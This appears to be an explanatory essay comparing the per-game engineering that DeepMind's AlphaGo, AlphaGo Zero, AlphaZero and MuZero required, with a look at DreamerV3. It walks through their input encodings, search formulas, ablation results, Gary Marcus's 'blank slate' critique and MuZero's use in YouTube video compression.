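# How much engineering each game-playing AI needed, and what that says about the AI-services picture

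## What did AlphaGo need that AlphaZero did without?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are far too many sequences for any computer to search to the end. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Over the next two years DeepMind rebuilt the program as AlphaGo Zero and then as AlphaZero. Each new version used less human knowledge of Go and played better, so comparing the three programs is a fairly good test of which parts of AlphaGo's engineering were necessary.

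### AlphaGo's pipeline

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. It has twenty authors. Eight of them built the search, twelve the neural networks and four the evaluation framework, with some people in more than one group. DeepMind's first paper on predicting Go moves with a deep network dates from December 2014, according to University of Alberta course notes, so the project took at least ten months to reach the Fan Hui match.

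The team began by training a 13-layer network to predict the moves of strong human players, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS Go Server. The network was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small filters all over the board, so a pattern learned in one corner could be recognized in another. A network like this, which assigns a probability to every legal move in a position, is called a "policy network". Training took about three weeks on 50 GPUs (graphics chips). The best version predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

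AlphaGo's input included features that took knowledge of Go to design. The team encoded each position as 48 "planes", each a 19 × 19 grid of ones and zeros marking one property at every point. Three planes show whose stone is where, and eight show how long ago each stone was played. Most of the others hold tactical facts computed in advance: how many liberties a group has (the empty points next to it; a group with none left comes off the board), how many stones a move would capture, how many of the player's own stones it would expose to capture, and whether it would win or escape a ladder, a forced chase that can run across the whole board.

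AlphaGo's extra input planes added little to its network's accuracy. When Silver and colleagues trained the match-sized network on just 12 planes, holding the stones and the move history, its accuracy fell only from 55.4% to 54.7%. The loss mattered more inside AlphaGo's search, where the 12-plane network won 34% of its games against the full one. Removing the move history as well reduced accuracy to 47.6% and its win rate to 15%.

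AlphaGo also used a second, much cruder policy for rollouts, in which the program quickly plays a position out to the end of the game to see who wins. The main network took 3 milliseconds per move, which was too slow for this, so the team built a linear model that used small local patterns of stones and a few handcrafted features for common-sense Go rules. They trained it on 8 million positions from another server. It took 2 microseconds per move and chose the same move as the human player 24.2% of the time.

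So far everything imitated people. Next came self-play, in which a system trains on games against copies or earlier versions of itself. The team copied the 13-layer network, set the copy against randomly chosen earlier versions, and adjusted its weights $\rho$ in the direction

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

where $p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the network gave to the move $a_t$ it played in position $s_t$, and $z_t$ is +1 if the player of that move went on to win and −1 if not. Moves from won games become more likely and moves from lost games less likely. After a day on 50 GPUs the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. With no search at all it also won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time.

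The last network, the "value network", estimates who will win from a given position. The team first trained it on the human games, but it overfitted. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one result, so the network memorised games, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on its training data and 0.37 on new positions. The team then generated 30 million positions by self-play, each from a separate game. Training on these took another week on 50 GPUs and gave errors of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions. Much of AlphaGo's engineering similarly required people who could see why a training run had gone wrong, but no knowledge of Go.

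Tree search joins the pieces. The program looks ahead by running many simulations, each of which walks down from the current position through a growing tree of possible continuations. At every step the simulation takes the move

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \big( Q(s_t,a) + u(s_t,a) \big), \qquad u(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $s$ is a position and $a$ a candidate move. $Q(s,a)$ is the average result, between −1 and +1, of the simulations that have gone through that move, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of those simulations. $P(s,a)$ is the prior probability that the policy network gave the move. The sum under the square root is the total number of visits to all moves $b$ from the same position. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$, which the team set to 5, controls how much weight exploration gets relative to results.

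The search occasionally tries moves with low priors, but visits them more often only if the results are good. Suppose that 100 simulations have passed through a position. Move A has a prior of 0.5, 60 visits and an average result of 0.1, so its score is 0.1 + 5 × 0.5 × 10/61, or about 0.51. Move B has a prior of 0.05, three visits and an average result of 0, so its score is 5 × 0.05 × 10/4, or about 0.63. The next simulation therefore tries B. If it also returns 0, B's score falls to about 0.50 and the search goes back to A.

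When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo scores the position $s_L$ there in two ways and mixes them:

$$V(s_L) = (1-\lambda)\, v_\theta(s_L) + \lambda z_L$$

The term $v_\theta(s_L)$ is the value network's estimate, $z_L$ is the outcome of one fast rollout, and the team set $\lambda$ to 0.5. The search adds the result to the average $Q$ of every move along the path. When the search ends, the program plays the most-visited move. For the prior $P$, the team used the network trained on human games because it worked better there than the stronger copy trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suppose this is because people pick a more varied set of promising moves. So even the finished program used what it had learned from human games to guide its search.

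Removing parts of AlphaGo one at a time showed how much each contributed to its strength. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the full single-machine program rated 2,890. It fell to 2,416 without the value network, to 2,177 without rollouts, and to 2,077 when a simple pattern-based policy replaced the policy network. The policy network alone, with no search, rated 1,517. The best commercial rival, Crazy Stone, rated 1,929. The drop of some 700 points without rollouts shows only how much this program depended on them, not that Go requires them, since AlphaGo Zero uses none and is much stronger.

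The single-machine AlphaGo ran on 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs and won 494 of 495 games against other programs. DeepMind used a version spread over many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, for the match against Fan Hui. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. In March 2016 a successor, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo Lee had larger networks, trained for several months and ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks.

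### What AlphaGo Zero took out

In 2017 came AlphaGo Zero, the work of seventeen authors, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It starts from random weights and never sees a human game. A single network $f_\theta$ takes a position $s$ and returns both move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$. In each self-play position the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations, guided by that network, and the share of visits to each move gives a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. These are usually much better than the network's own first guess. When the game ends with result $z$, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

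$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the network's predicted result is close to the actual one. The second is small when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The last, scaled by a constant $c$, keeps the network's weights from growing too large. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to copy. The search replaces the human experts who supplied the moves to copy in AlphaGo.

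Per-game engineering is the work a team has to redo for each game. The table divides it into seven kinds and shows what changed in each. The last column covers AlphaZero.

| Kind | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodings | 48 input planes, most with tactics worked out in advance | 17 planes: stones over the last eight positions, colour to play | 17 planes for Go, 119 for chess, 362 for shogi; a new move encoding for chess and for shogi |
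| Interface | Exact board, legal moves, a simulator of the rules | Same | Same, with a simulator for each game |
| Architecture | Separate policy and value networks, plus a linear rollout policy | One residual network with two outputs | Same design for all three games |
| Data | Human games from two servers, then self-play | Self-play only, with each position rotated and reflected | Self-play only, without rotations or reflections |
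| Reward | Win or loss | Win or loss | Win, draw or loss |
| Infrastructure | 50 GPUs per training stage; up to 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs in play | 64 GPU workers and 19 CPU servers to train the network; 4 TPUs in play | 5,000 TPUs to generate games, 64 to train; 4 in play |
| Hand-written rules | Rollout patterns, a filter on "sensible" moves | A scoring rule and a cap on game length | A scoring rule for Go, caps on game length |

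Training without human data made AlphaGo Zero weaker only at first. The team trained a second network of the same design on the human games from KGS. This network was better at predicting human moves and stronger at the start, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero had also passed AlphaGo Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, using 4 TPUs while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

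Two changes to the network architecture, neither of which contains any knowledge of Go, accounted for a large part of the improvement. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same fixed set of self-play games to separate the effect of the network design from that of the learning algorithm. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional layers with a residual network, an image-recognition design in which blocks of layers add corrections to their input, gained over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one gained about 600 more.

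AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, is a useful comparison for judging how much the handcrafted features and rollouts mattered. It had AlphaGo Zero's network and training algorithm, but kept the handcrafted inputs, the rollouts and the start from human games. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, Master 4,858, and a larger AlphaGo Zero 5,185 after 40 days and 29 million games. Most of the improvement therefore came while the Go knowledge was still in place. Removing it afterwards caused no visible loss of strength, and Zero beat Master 89–11. But because Master differs from Zero in all three respects, we cannot tell from the match which of them made Master weaker, and Zero's 40-day run may account for some of the margin. Removing the Go knowledge may also have left a small weakness that does not show up in the ratings. A comment under *Inside the mind of a superhuman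 Go model* describes positions in which Leela Zero, an open-source program with the same design, misjudges whether a large group is about to run out of liberties. AlphaGo was given liberty counts as an input.

Reward and interface hardly changed, since both are easy to specify for Go. The result of a game is the reward, and the rules fix what a player sees and may do. Scoring needed more care. People stop playing once they agree whose territory is whose, and human scoring is not well defined for a game that stops earlier, as games between random players do. The team therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor rules, which give every final board a definite score, and kept Chinese rules for the matches. Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero*, a blog analysis of the paper, suggests that learning could then start from random games, where the player with more stones on the board tends to win. The value output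 can learn that crude signal first, and the search can then find that capturing stones is good.

Silver and colleagues list what they kept: the rules as a perfect simulator, the scoring rule, an input shaped like the 19 × 19 board, and the fact that a Go position means the same after rotation or reflection. They say anyone teaching the method a different game of the same type would have to replace these. An automatic optimiser chose the search settings for Go alone.

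### One algorithm, three games

Two months later the group did replace them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which the group trained on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go again. A journal version followed in 2018.

Some parts of AlphaGo Zero didn't suit chess and shogi. AlphaGo Zero used the fact that a Go position can be rotated without changing the game. This isn't true in chess, where pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero doesn't use symmetries in any game, including Go. Because chess and shogi can end in draws, AlphaZero estimates the expected result instead of the chance of winning. Its training loop is also simpler. AlphaGo Zero generated games with its best network so far, which it replaced only when a new network won more than 55% of a 400-game trial, whereas AlphaZero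 always uses its latest weights. AlphaZero also uses the same search settings for all three games, with one exception.

In the preprint's 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the champion chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the champion shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go, and in chess AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours. Training was this short because 5,000 TPUs generated games at once. A single TPU would have needed about five years to generate the chess games.

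These results are strong evidence of generality because the opponent contained so much chess knowledge. Stockfish scored positions with handcrafted terms for pawn structure, king safety, trapped pieces and much else, refined over decades of computer chess. It also had rules for which lines to cut short, an opening book and tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero had none of this, and it examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also used Monte Carlo tree search, even though earlier chess programs that did so had been much weaker than those using the traditional alpha-beta search.

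The evidence from Go is weaker. AlphaZero, which didn't use the symmetries, beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. But AlphaZero had trained on 21 million games and its opponent on 4.9 million. The symmetries had let AlphaGo Zero get eight training positions out of every one it played, and AlphaZero may have made up for their absence with more computation.

The team trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of chess, shogi and Go. The same training procedure works for all three games, but each trained player, meaning the finished network with its search, can play only the game it was trained on.

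### What each new game still required

AlphaZero needed a separate simulator for each game, a program that implements the rules. Its search uses the simulator constantly to determine which position follows from a move, whether the game is over and who has won, so AlphaZero doesn't have to learn how a knight moves. MuZero, a later DeepMind system, learned to play without a simulator inside its search.

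The input planes also come from the rules. Go needs 17. Chess needs 14 for each of the last eight positions, with one for each of the six piece types on each side and two for repeated positions. Seven more cover colour, move count, castling rights and the fifty-move rule, which brings the total to 119. Shogi has more kinds of piece, and players hold captured pieces and can return them to the board, so it needs 362.

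Encoding moves takes a little more thought. A Go move is a point on the board or a pass, so 362 numbers cover all the possibilities. A chess move has a starting square, a destination and sometimes a promotion, so AlphaZero uses an output of 8 × 8 × 73 cells. The 8 × 8 grid gives the starting square, and the 73 layers describe how the piece moves from there. Fifty-six layers cover straight and diagonal moves of one to seven squares in eight directions, and eight cover knight moves. The last nine are for a pawn that reaches the far side and becomes a knight, bishop or rook, either by moving straight ahead or by capturing to either side. A pawn that reaches the far side through any other layer becomes a queen.

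White's opening move of the king's pawn from e2 to e4 is represented by the cell at e2 in the layer "north, two squares", and the number in that cell is the probability that the network gives the move. A bishop's move from f1 to b5 is represented by the cell at f1 in the layer "north-west, four squares". The cell does not identify the moving piece, because the position already shows which piece is on the starting square. There are 64 × 73 = 4,672 cells, and only 20 of them represent legal moves in the starting position. The program uses the rules again to set the rest to zero, then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

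Shogi moves are encoded in the same way, but with different layers. The board is 9 × 9, so straight and diagonal moves of up to eight squares take 64 layers. The knight jumps only forward, which takes two more. Many pieces can promote when they reach the far part of the board, often at the player's choice, so all 66 layers are repeated for moves with promotion. The last seven layers are for drops, in which a player puts a captured piece back on the board. A dropped piece has no starting square, so its move is recorded at the square where it lands. Dropping a pawn on the centre square, for example, is the centre cell of the "drop a pawn" layer. The total is 9 × 9 × 139 = 11,259 cells.

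Designing this requires someone who knows the rules of shogi, but not a strong player, and the details seem to matter little. Silver and colleagues also tried a flat list of moves for chess and shogi, which made training slightly slower but gave almost the same final result.

The one search setting that varied was the exploration noise. During self-play the program mixes random noise into the prior probabilities at the root of the search:

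$$P(s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_a + \varepsilon\,\eta_a, \qquad \boldsymbol{\eta} \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha)$$

The weight $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, and $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ is a random set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly the noise spreads. With a small $\alpha$, nearly all of the noise falls on a few moves. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of legal moves. With 250 moves to choose from, evenly spread noise would raise each move's probability too little to get it tried. Setting $\alpha$ is also per-game engineering, but it involves only one number, which follows from the number of legal moves. The caps on game length, which the team set from typical games, required about as little engineering.

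### How blank was the slate?

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, with no domain knowledge except the rules. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus calls this badly overstated. He treats cognition as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in forms of representation, built-in knowledge and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. He points out that in the AlphaGo line, programmers supplied the tree search, the convolutional layers, the board structure and the rules, and the systems learned none of these. Somebody who knew both games also decided to use rotations in AlphaGo Zero but not in a chess program. Most of AlphaGo Zero's authors, including Fan Hui, knew Go well, and ten had worked on the original AlphaGo.

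Marcus's best comparison is with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games. That system had no rules, no game-specific representation beyond the screen, the score and the joystick moves, no special treatment of the data and no tree search. Marcus doubts that it could have learned top-level Go. If it could not, he argues, part of AlphaGo's strength comes from what its builders added, and the program illustrates "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

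There is little dispute about the facts. DeepMind's papers openly list the simulator, the board-shaped input and the other built-in parts, and Marcus objects to the wording around that list. He is also right about the importance of tree search. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's finished network rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. With search, it rated 5,185. That gap understates search's contribution, because the network had learned by copying the search. Marcus's Atari argument is weaker, because he is only guessing that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go, failed and did not report it.

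Whether AlphaZero was a blank slate is a different question from how much work each new game takes. DeepMind built the tree search once and carried it from Go to chess and shogi with the same settings. It reused the convolutional layers as well, although Silver and colleagues thought them less suited to chess, where a queen can cross the board in one move. Marcus has a stronger objection when he says that each trained copy can play only one game on one board, with rules supplied by a programmer, whereas a person can pick up a new game from an explanation. Later open-source Go programs did train one network for several board sizes, so the restriction to one board was not inherent in the method. But AlphaZero still needed a programmer to supply the rules, and it had to be trained from scratch for every game.

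The results also support a distinction Marcus draws between kinds of games. He accepts that the same machinery may well reach superhuman play in other games of this class, which have two players, strictly opposed interests, no chance, no hidden information and a fixed set of discrete moves. For a new game of this kind, the human contribution had shrunk to a simulator, two encodings, a noise setting and a length cap. Outside this class, he expected systems to need different built-in parts. DeepStack, a strong 2017 poker program, had already needed its own, and he thought a system for Diplomacy, where players form and break alliances, would need some grasp of what other people believe and want.

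## How much work for each game does MuZero leave?

AlphaZero needed a program that implemented the rules to look even one move ahead. DeepMind's MuZero learns a substitute for that program and uses it to search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero performed on the three board games and on 57 video games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. People who think that general methods can replace per-game engineering often cite this result. The paper's appendices list what the team changed between kinds of game, so we can check the claim setting by setting. All 57 Atari games shared one configuration, but the board games needed a different one. In every case, people had already built the environment in which MuZero played.

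### Planning inside a learned model

Where AlphaZero's search consults a simulator for the next position, the legal moves and the end of the game, MuZero uses a neural network made up of three functions:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\ldots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far, $o_1$ to $o_t$, into a hidden state $s^0$, a block of numbers representing the current situation. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an imagined action $a^k$, and returns a predicted reward $r^k$ and the next hidden state $s^k$. Like AlphaZero's network, the prediction function $f$ returns move probabilities $\mathbf{p}^k$ and a value $v^k$, but it works from a hidden state instead of a real position. The superscript $k$ counts imagined steps, and $\theta$ stands for the weights of all three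 functions.

A hidden state only has to carry enough information to predict rewards, values and good moves, so it doesn't have to look like a board or a screen. In a video game, that information is far less than what is on the screen. Earlier systems that planned in Atari games with learned models mostly tried to predict the images, and they scored well below systems that didn't plan.

The search is close to AlphaZero's. At each imagined step it takes the action

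$$a^k = \arg\max_a\left[\overline{Q}(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)\right]$$

where $P$ is the prior probability and $N$ the visit count, as before. The team set $c_1$ to 1.25 and $c_2$ to 19,652, so for searches of this size the last bracket stays close to 1.25. The new part is $\overline{Q}$, the average return rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found so far in the tree. Results in Go have a fixed range, but one Atari game may pay out tens of points and another hundreds of thousands. The team could have rescaled by each game's maximum score, but then someone would have had to supply that number for every game. A better formula removed a piece of per-game engineering.

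Here is one simulation, with invented numbers. MuZero is playing a maze game and has run 16 of its 50 simulations from the current screen:

- "Left" has a prior of 0.6, 12 visits and an average return of 270 points.
- "Right" has a prior of 0.3, 3 visits and an average of 280.
- "Up" has a prior of 0.1, one visit and an average of 240.

The lowest and highest values in the tree are 220 and 320, so the rescaled averages are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. Left scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 4/13 × 1.25, or about 0.73. Right scores 0.6 + 0.3 × 4/4 × 1.25, or about 0.98, and up scores 0.45. The simulation therefore goes right, to a hidden state that the dynamics function has already computed along with a predicted reward of 10. From there the formula picks "up", which the search has not yet tried in that state. The dynamics function produces a new hidden state and a reward of 0, and the prediction function values the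 new state at 300. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.997 per step, the estimated return for the whole path is

$$G = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \gamma^2 v^2 = 10 + 0 + 0.994 \times 300 \approx 308$$

This raises the average for "right" from 280 to 287. The real game does not advance until MuZero has run 50 simulations and picked an action, favouring those with the most visits.

Training makes the imagined steps agree with what really happened. The program picks a moment $t$ from a stored game, computes the hidden state, and then feeds the dynamics function the next $K = 5$ actions that the player actually took. It adjusts the weights to reduce

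$$\text{loss} = c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell_{\text{reward}}(r_t^k, u_{t+k}) + \ell_{\text{value}}(v_t^k, z_{t+k}) + \ell_{\text{policy}}(\mathbf{p}_t^k, \boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k})\Big]$$

The three terms in the bracket compare the predicted reward with the real reward $u$, the predicted value with a target $z$, and the predicted move probabilities with the probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ that the search produced at that moment. In board games $z$ is the final result. Atari games can last half an hour, so there the target is

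$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

which adds up the next $n = 10$ real rewards and uses the search's own estimate $\nu$ for everything after them. No term mentions the rules. The network comes to give illegal moves almost no probability because they never occur in the games it trains on.

### Results

In Go, MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero, though its network had 16 residual blocks and AlphaZero's had 20. In chess and shogi it matched AlphaZero. The learned model also worked well in searches much longer than those used in training. MuZero trained on Go with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but with ten seconds per move it still played about as well as an AlphaZero that had the same time and used the true rules.

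Schrittwieser and colleagues report Atari scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a human tester. MuZero's median over the 57 games was 2,041% and its mean was 4,999%. The previous best system, R2D2, which learns without a model or search, had a median of 1,921% and a mean of 4,025% after nearly twice as much play as MuZero. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the testers were not champions. MuZero scored about 243,000 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with the tester's 7,000, but *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) gives the human record as 290,000. In Asteroids, MuZero scored about 679,000, while the record is over 10 million. MuZero's games stopped after 30 minutes, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the Atari results don't show that MuZero can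 beat the best human players. In six games it did worse than the tester. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to do many things right before earning any points.

Search during play mattered much less in Atari than in Go. Extra simulations stopped helping at around 100, and MuZero played well even without search, taking the move its network rated highest. Search during training still had a large effect. When the team trained the same network on Ms. Pac-Man with R2D2's learning rule in place of search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

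The team trained a new player from random weights for every game, so the results describe 60 separate players. Each board game used 1,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 to train the network. Each Atari game used 32 TPUs to generate games and 8 to train the network for 12 hours, or 480 TPU-hours in total.

### Two configurations

The table gives the main settings that differ between the two groups of games.

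| Setting | Go, chess, shogi | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Last 8 board positions; last 100 in chess | Last 32 colour frames at 96 × 96 pixels, with the last 32 actions |
| Action, as input to the dynamics function | 1 plane in Go, 8 in chess, 11 in shogi | One of 18 joystick actions, copied across planes |
| Discount | 1 | 0.997 |
| Reward | Final result only, with no reward term in the loss | Every change in the score |
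| Value target | Final result | Ten real rewards, then the search's estimate |
| Loss for values | Squared error | Cross-entropy over 601 categories, after compressing large scores |
| Simulations per move | 800 | 50 |
| Start of the network | Works at the size of the board | Extra layers that shrink the screen to 6 × 6 |
| Stored experience | Last million games, sampled evenly | 125,000 sequences of 200 moves, favouring those with large prediction errors |
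| Exploration | AlphaZero's scheme | Random choice among searched actions throughout, less random as training goes on |

Most of these differences follow from general properties of the games, such as how long they last, how large the scores get and whether the input is a picture. An engineer could choose these settings without having played any of the games. Some were also chosen for convenience. For example, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 50 simulations in Atari to save time and found that the exact number made little difference.

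The longer chess history is an exception. The team increased it from 8 positions to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly. Under chess rules, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side, or 100 positions, without a capture or a pawn move. AlphaZero's search could use a simulator to check whether a game was drawn, but MuZero's cannot, so somebody who knew the rule had to make sure the input contained enough information to infer a draw.

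For a new board game, MuZero needs slightly more engineering than AlphaZero, because engineers must also encode moves as inputs to its dynamics function. In chess, this encoding takes eight planes: one for the square a piece leaves, two for its destination and five for promotion. For board games, MuZero also keeps AlphaZero's exploration noise, which has a separate setting for each game.

MuZero still needs a program for the rules of each board game. It doesn't use one inside its search, but every game of self-play takes place in a real environment, which carries out each chosen move and returns the new position and the result. The environment also supplies the legal moves at the root of the search, and MuZero excludes all others. A team that wanted MuZero to learn a new board game would therefore have to write the same simulator as for AlphaZero. The learned model saves work only where the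 system can act in an environment but cannot try out moves in advance, as with much physical equipment.

The 57 Atari games are better evidence for generality. They include shooting, racing, boxing and maze games, and MuZero used the same settings for all of them. But long before MuZero, researchers had packaged these games in the Arcade Learning Environment, which gives every game the same kind of screen, the same 18 actions, a score and a signal when the game ends. They did that work separately for each game. The result shows that once a set of games has a common interface and a score, learning to play another of them can take no new engineering.

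Myne, Leahy and Soklaski (2022), in *Knowledge-Integrated Informed AI for National Security*, object that MuZero does without the rules only by using far more computing power and time, which they suggest is wasteful. The comparison with AlphaZero doesn't support this. A simulation takes about the same amount of computation in both systems, and MuZero used fewer chips, although they were of a newer generation. The objection is stronger as an argument against using MuZero's method when the rules are known and easy to program, as in chess, where learning them didn't improve playing strength.

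Using MuZero also takes expertise that a list of settings doesn't show. DeepMind did not release its implementation, and Hafner and colleagues say the algorithm's several complex components make it hard to reproduce. Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023), in *MiniZero*, built an open version and compared AlphaZero, MuZero and two variants on small-board Go, Othello and the Atari games. The best algorithm and number of simulations varied from game to game. They also made the search value an untried move a little below its neighbours in board games, to avoid wasting time on it, but about the same as its neighbours in Atari, to encourage exploration.

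### MuZero outside games

In *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (February 2022), DeepMind announced that MuZero was helping to compress videos for YouTube. The task is a useful test because nobody had prepared it as a benchmark for learning algorithms.

A program that compresses video in the VP9 format chooses a number from 0 to 255 for each frame. A low number keeps the picture sharp but uses more data. The program aims for the best overall quality within a target size. This takes planning, because if it uses too much data on a slow opening, it will have too little left for a fast ending. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) treated each frame as a move and each video as a game.

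The reward was the hardest part. The usual approach is to reward quality and subtract a penalty for going over the limit, but the right penalty differs from video to video. The team tried this and found it difficult to tune and poor in its results. They then had MuZero compete against its own past. For every pair of a video and a target size, the system keeps a running average of earlier quality, $P_{\text{EMA}}$, and of earlier overshoot, $O_{\text{EMA}}$, meaning how far the result exceeded the target. A new attempt with quality $P$ and overshoot $O$ earns

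$$\text{Return} = \operatorname{sgn}(P - P_{\text{EMA}})\cdot \mathbb{1}[O_{\text{EMA}} \le 0,\; O \le 0] \;-\; \operatorname{sgn}\big(\max(O,0) - \max(O_{\text{EMA}},0)\big)$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}$ is +1, 0 or −1 according to the sign of its argument, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If past attempts stayed within the limit and the new one does too, with higher quality, it earns +1. If the new one exceeds the limit, it earns −1 however good it looks. As the system improves, so does the average it has to beat.

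The team made many other changes. The input is a set of statistics that the compression software gathers in a first pass over the video, and part of an appendix lists these features and explains how to prepare them. The representation network processes them with a transformer, a design best known from language models. The prediction network has extra outputs that forecast other measurements of the encoding, each with its own term in the loss. The search runs 200 simulations per frame. The three learned functions, the tree search and the basic training loop stayed the same.

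On 3,062 five-second clips, the adapted system needed on average 6.28% less data than the standard method for the same quality. The gain in use was smaller, at 4% across a large number of videos, according to a DeepMind figure quoted by The Decoder. Zhernov told Fortune (2022) that the system was running on most YouTube videos.

The paper covers one product and has 19 authors, from DeepMind and Google. They didn't have to invent a planning algorithm, which saved them a lot of work. But they had to decide what the system would observe, design a new way to score it, and change the network. The Atari benchmark came with this kind of work already done or made it unnecessary.

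### From MuZero to DreamerV3

Later versions of MuZero each addressed a limit of the original. The original's dynamics function returns a single next state, so it can't represent a dice roll, and Stochastic MuZero adds a way to do so. Sampled MuZero handles continuous actions, such as the angle of a robot's joint, by searching over a sample of them. Gumbel MuZero changes how the search picks moves to examine, so that training works with as few as two simulations per move.

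Other versions of MuZero learn from less play, but their configurations also differ from the original. Schrittwieser and colleagues built one, MuZero Reanalyze, which searches old games again with its latest weights to produce fresh training targets. With 200 million frames per game, one-hundredth of the original amount, it reached a median of 731% of the human tester's score. The team also changed how often it reused each position, how much weight it gave to the value term and how many real rewards went into the value target. EfficientZero, from another group, learns Atari games from about two hours of play. It changes its settings on a schedule during training and resets levels early to vary its experience.

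Hafner and colleagues first released DreamerV3 in 2023 as an attempt to stop adjusting settings altogether. Like MuZero, it learns a model of its environment. This "world model" turns each observation into a compact state and predicts how that state will change. A second network, the actor, trains on 15-step sequences simulated with the world model, and a third, the critic, estimates the reward that would follow those steps. In the real game, the actor chooses its moves directly, without the search that MuZero uses.

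Settings usually have to change between tasks because quantities differ in size. A network tuned for rewards of 1 can become unstable when rewards reach 10,000. Dreamer compresses large numbers with the function

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

which turns 10 into 2.4 and 10,000 into 9.2, and leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged. It applies this directly to numerical inputs and uses a related encoding for rewards and values. The actor has a similar problem with exploration. It gets a small bonus for varied behaviour, and if rewards are large the bonus becomes too small to matter. Dreamer therefore divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only when that gap is greater than 1, because scaling up very small returns would amplify noise. One size of bonus then works everywhere.

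The journal version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025), reports results on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari, 3D mazes and simulated robots. With one set of learning settings, Dreamer matched or beat the specialised systems in most of the groups, though many of those systems had been tuned for their group. With 200 million frames per Atari game, it outperformed MuZero overall, using one GPU per player. Results still varied widely between games. In the preprint's table, MuZero scores five times as much as Dreamer in Alien, while Dreamer scores more than twice as much as MuZero in Battle Zone.

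The settings were not entirely fixed. The team varied the amount of training per step of play between groups to suit how much play each benchmark allowed. In the preprint, this amount was 32 times higher for one set of small diagnostic tasks than for Atari. The parts of the network that process the input also differ between images and lists of numbers.

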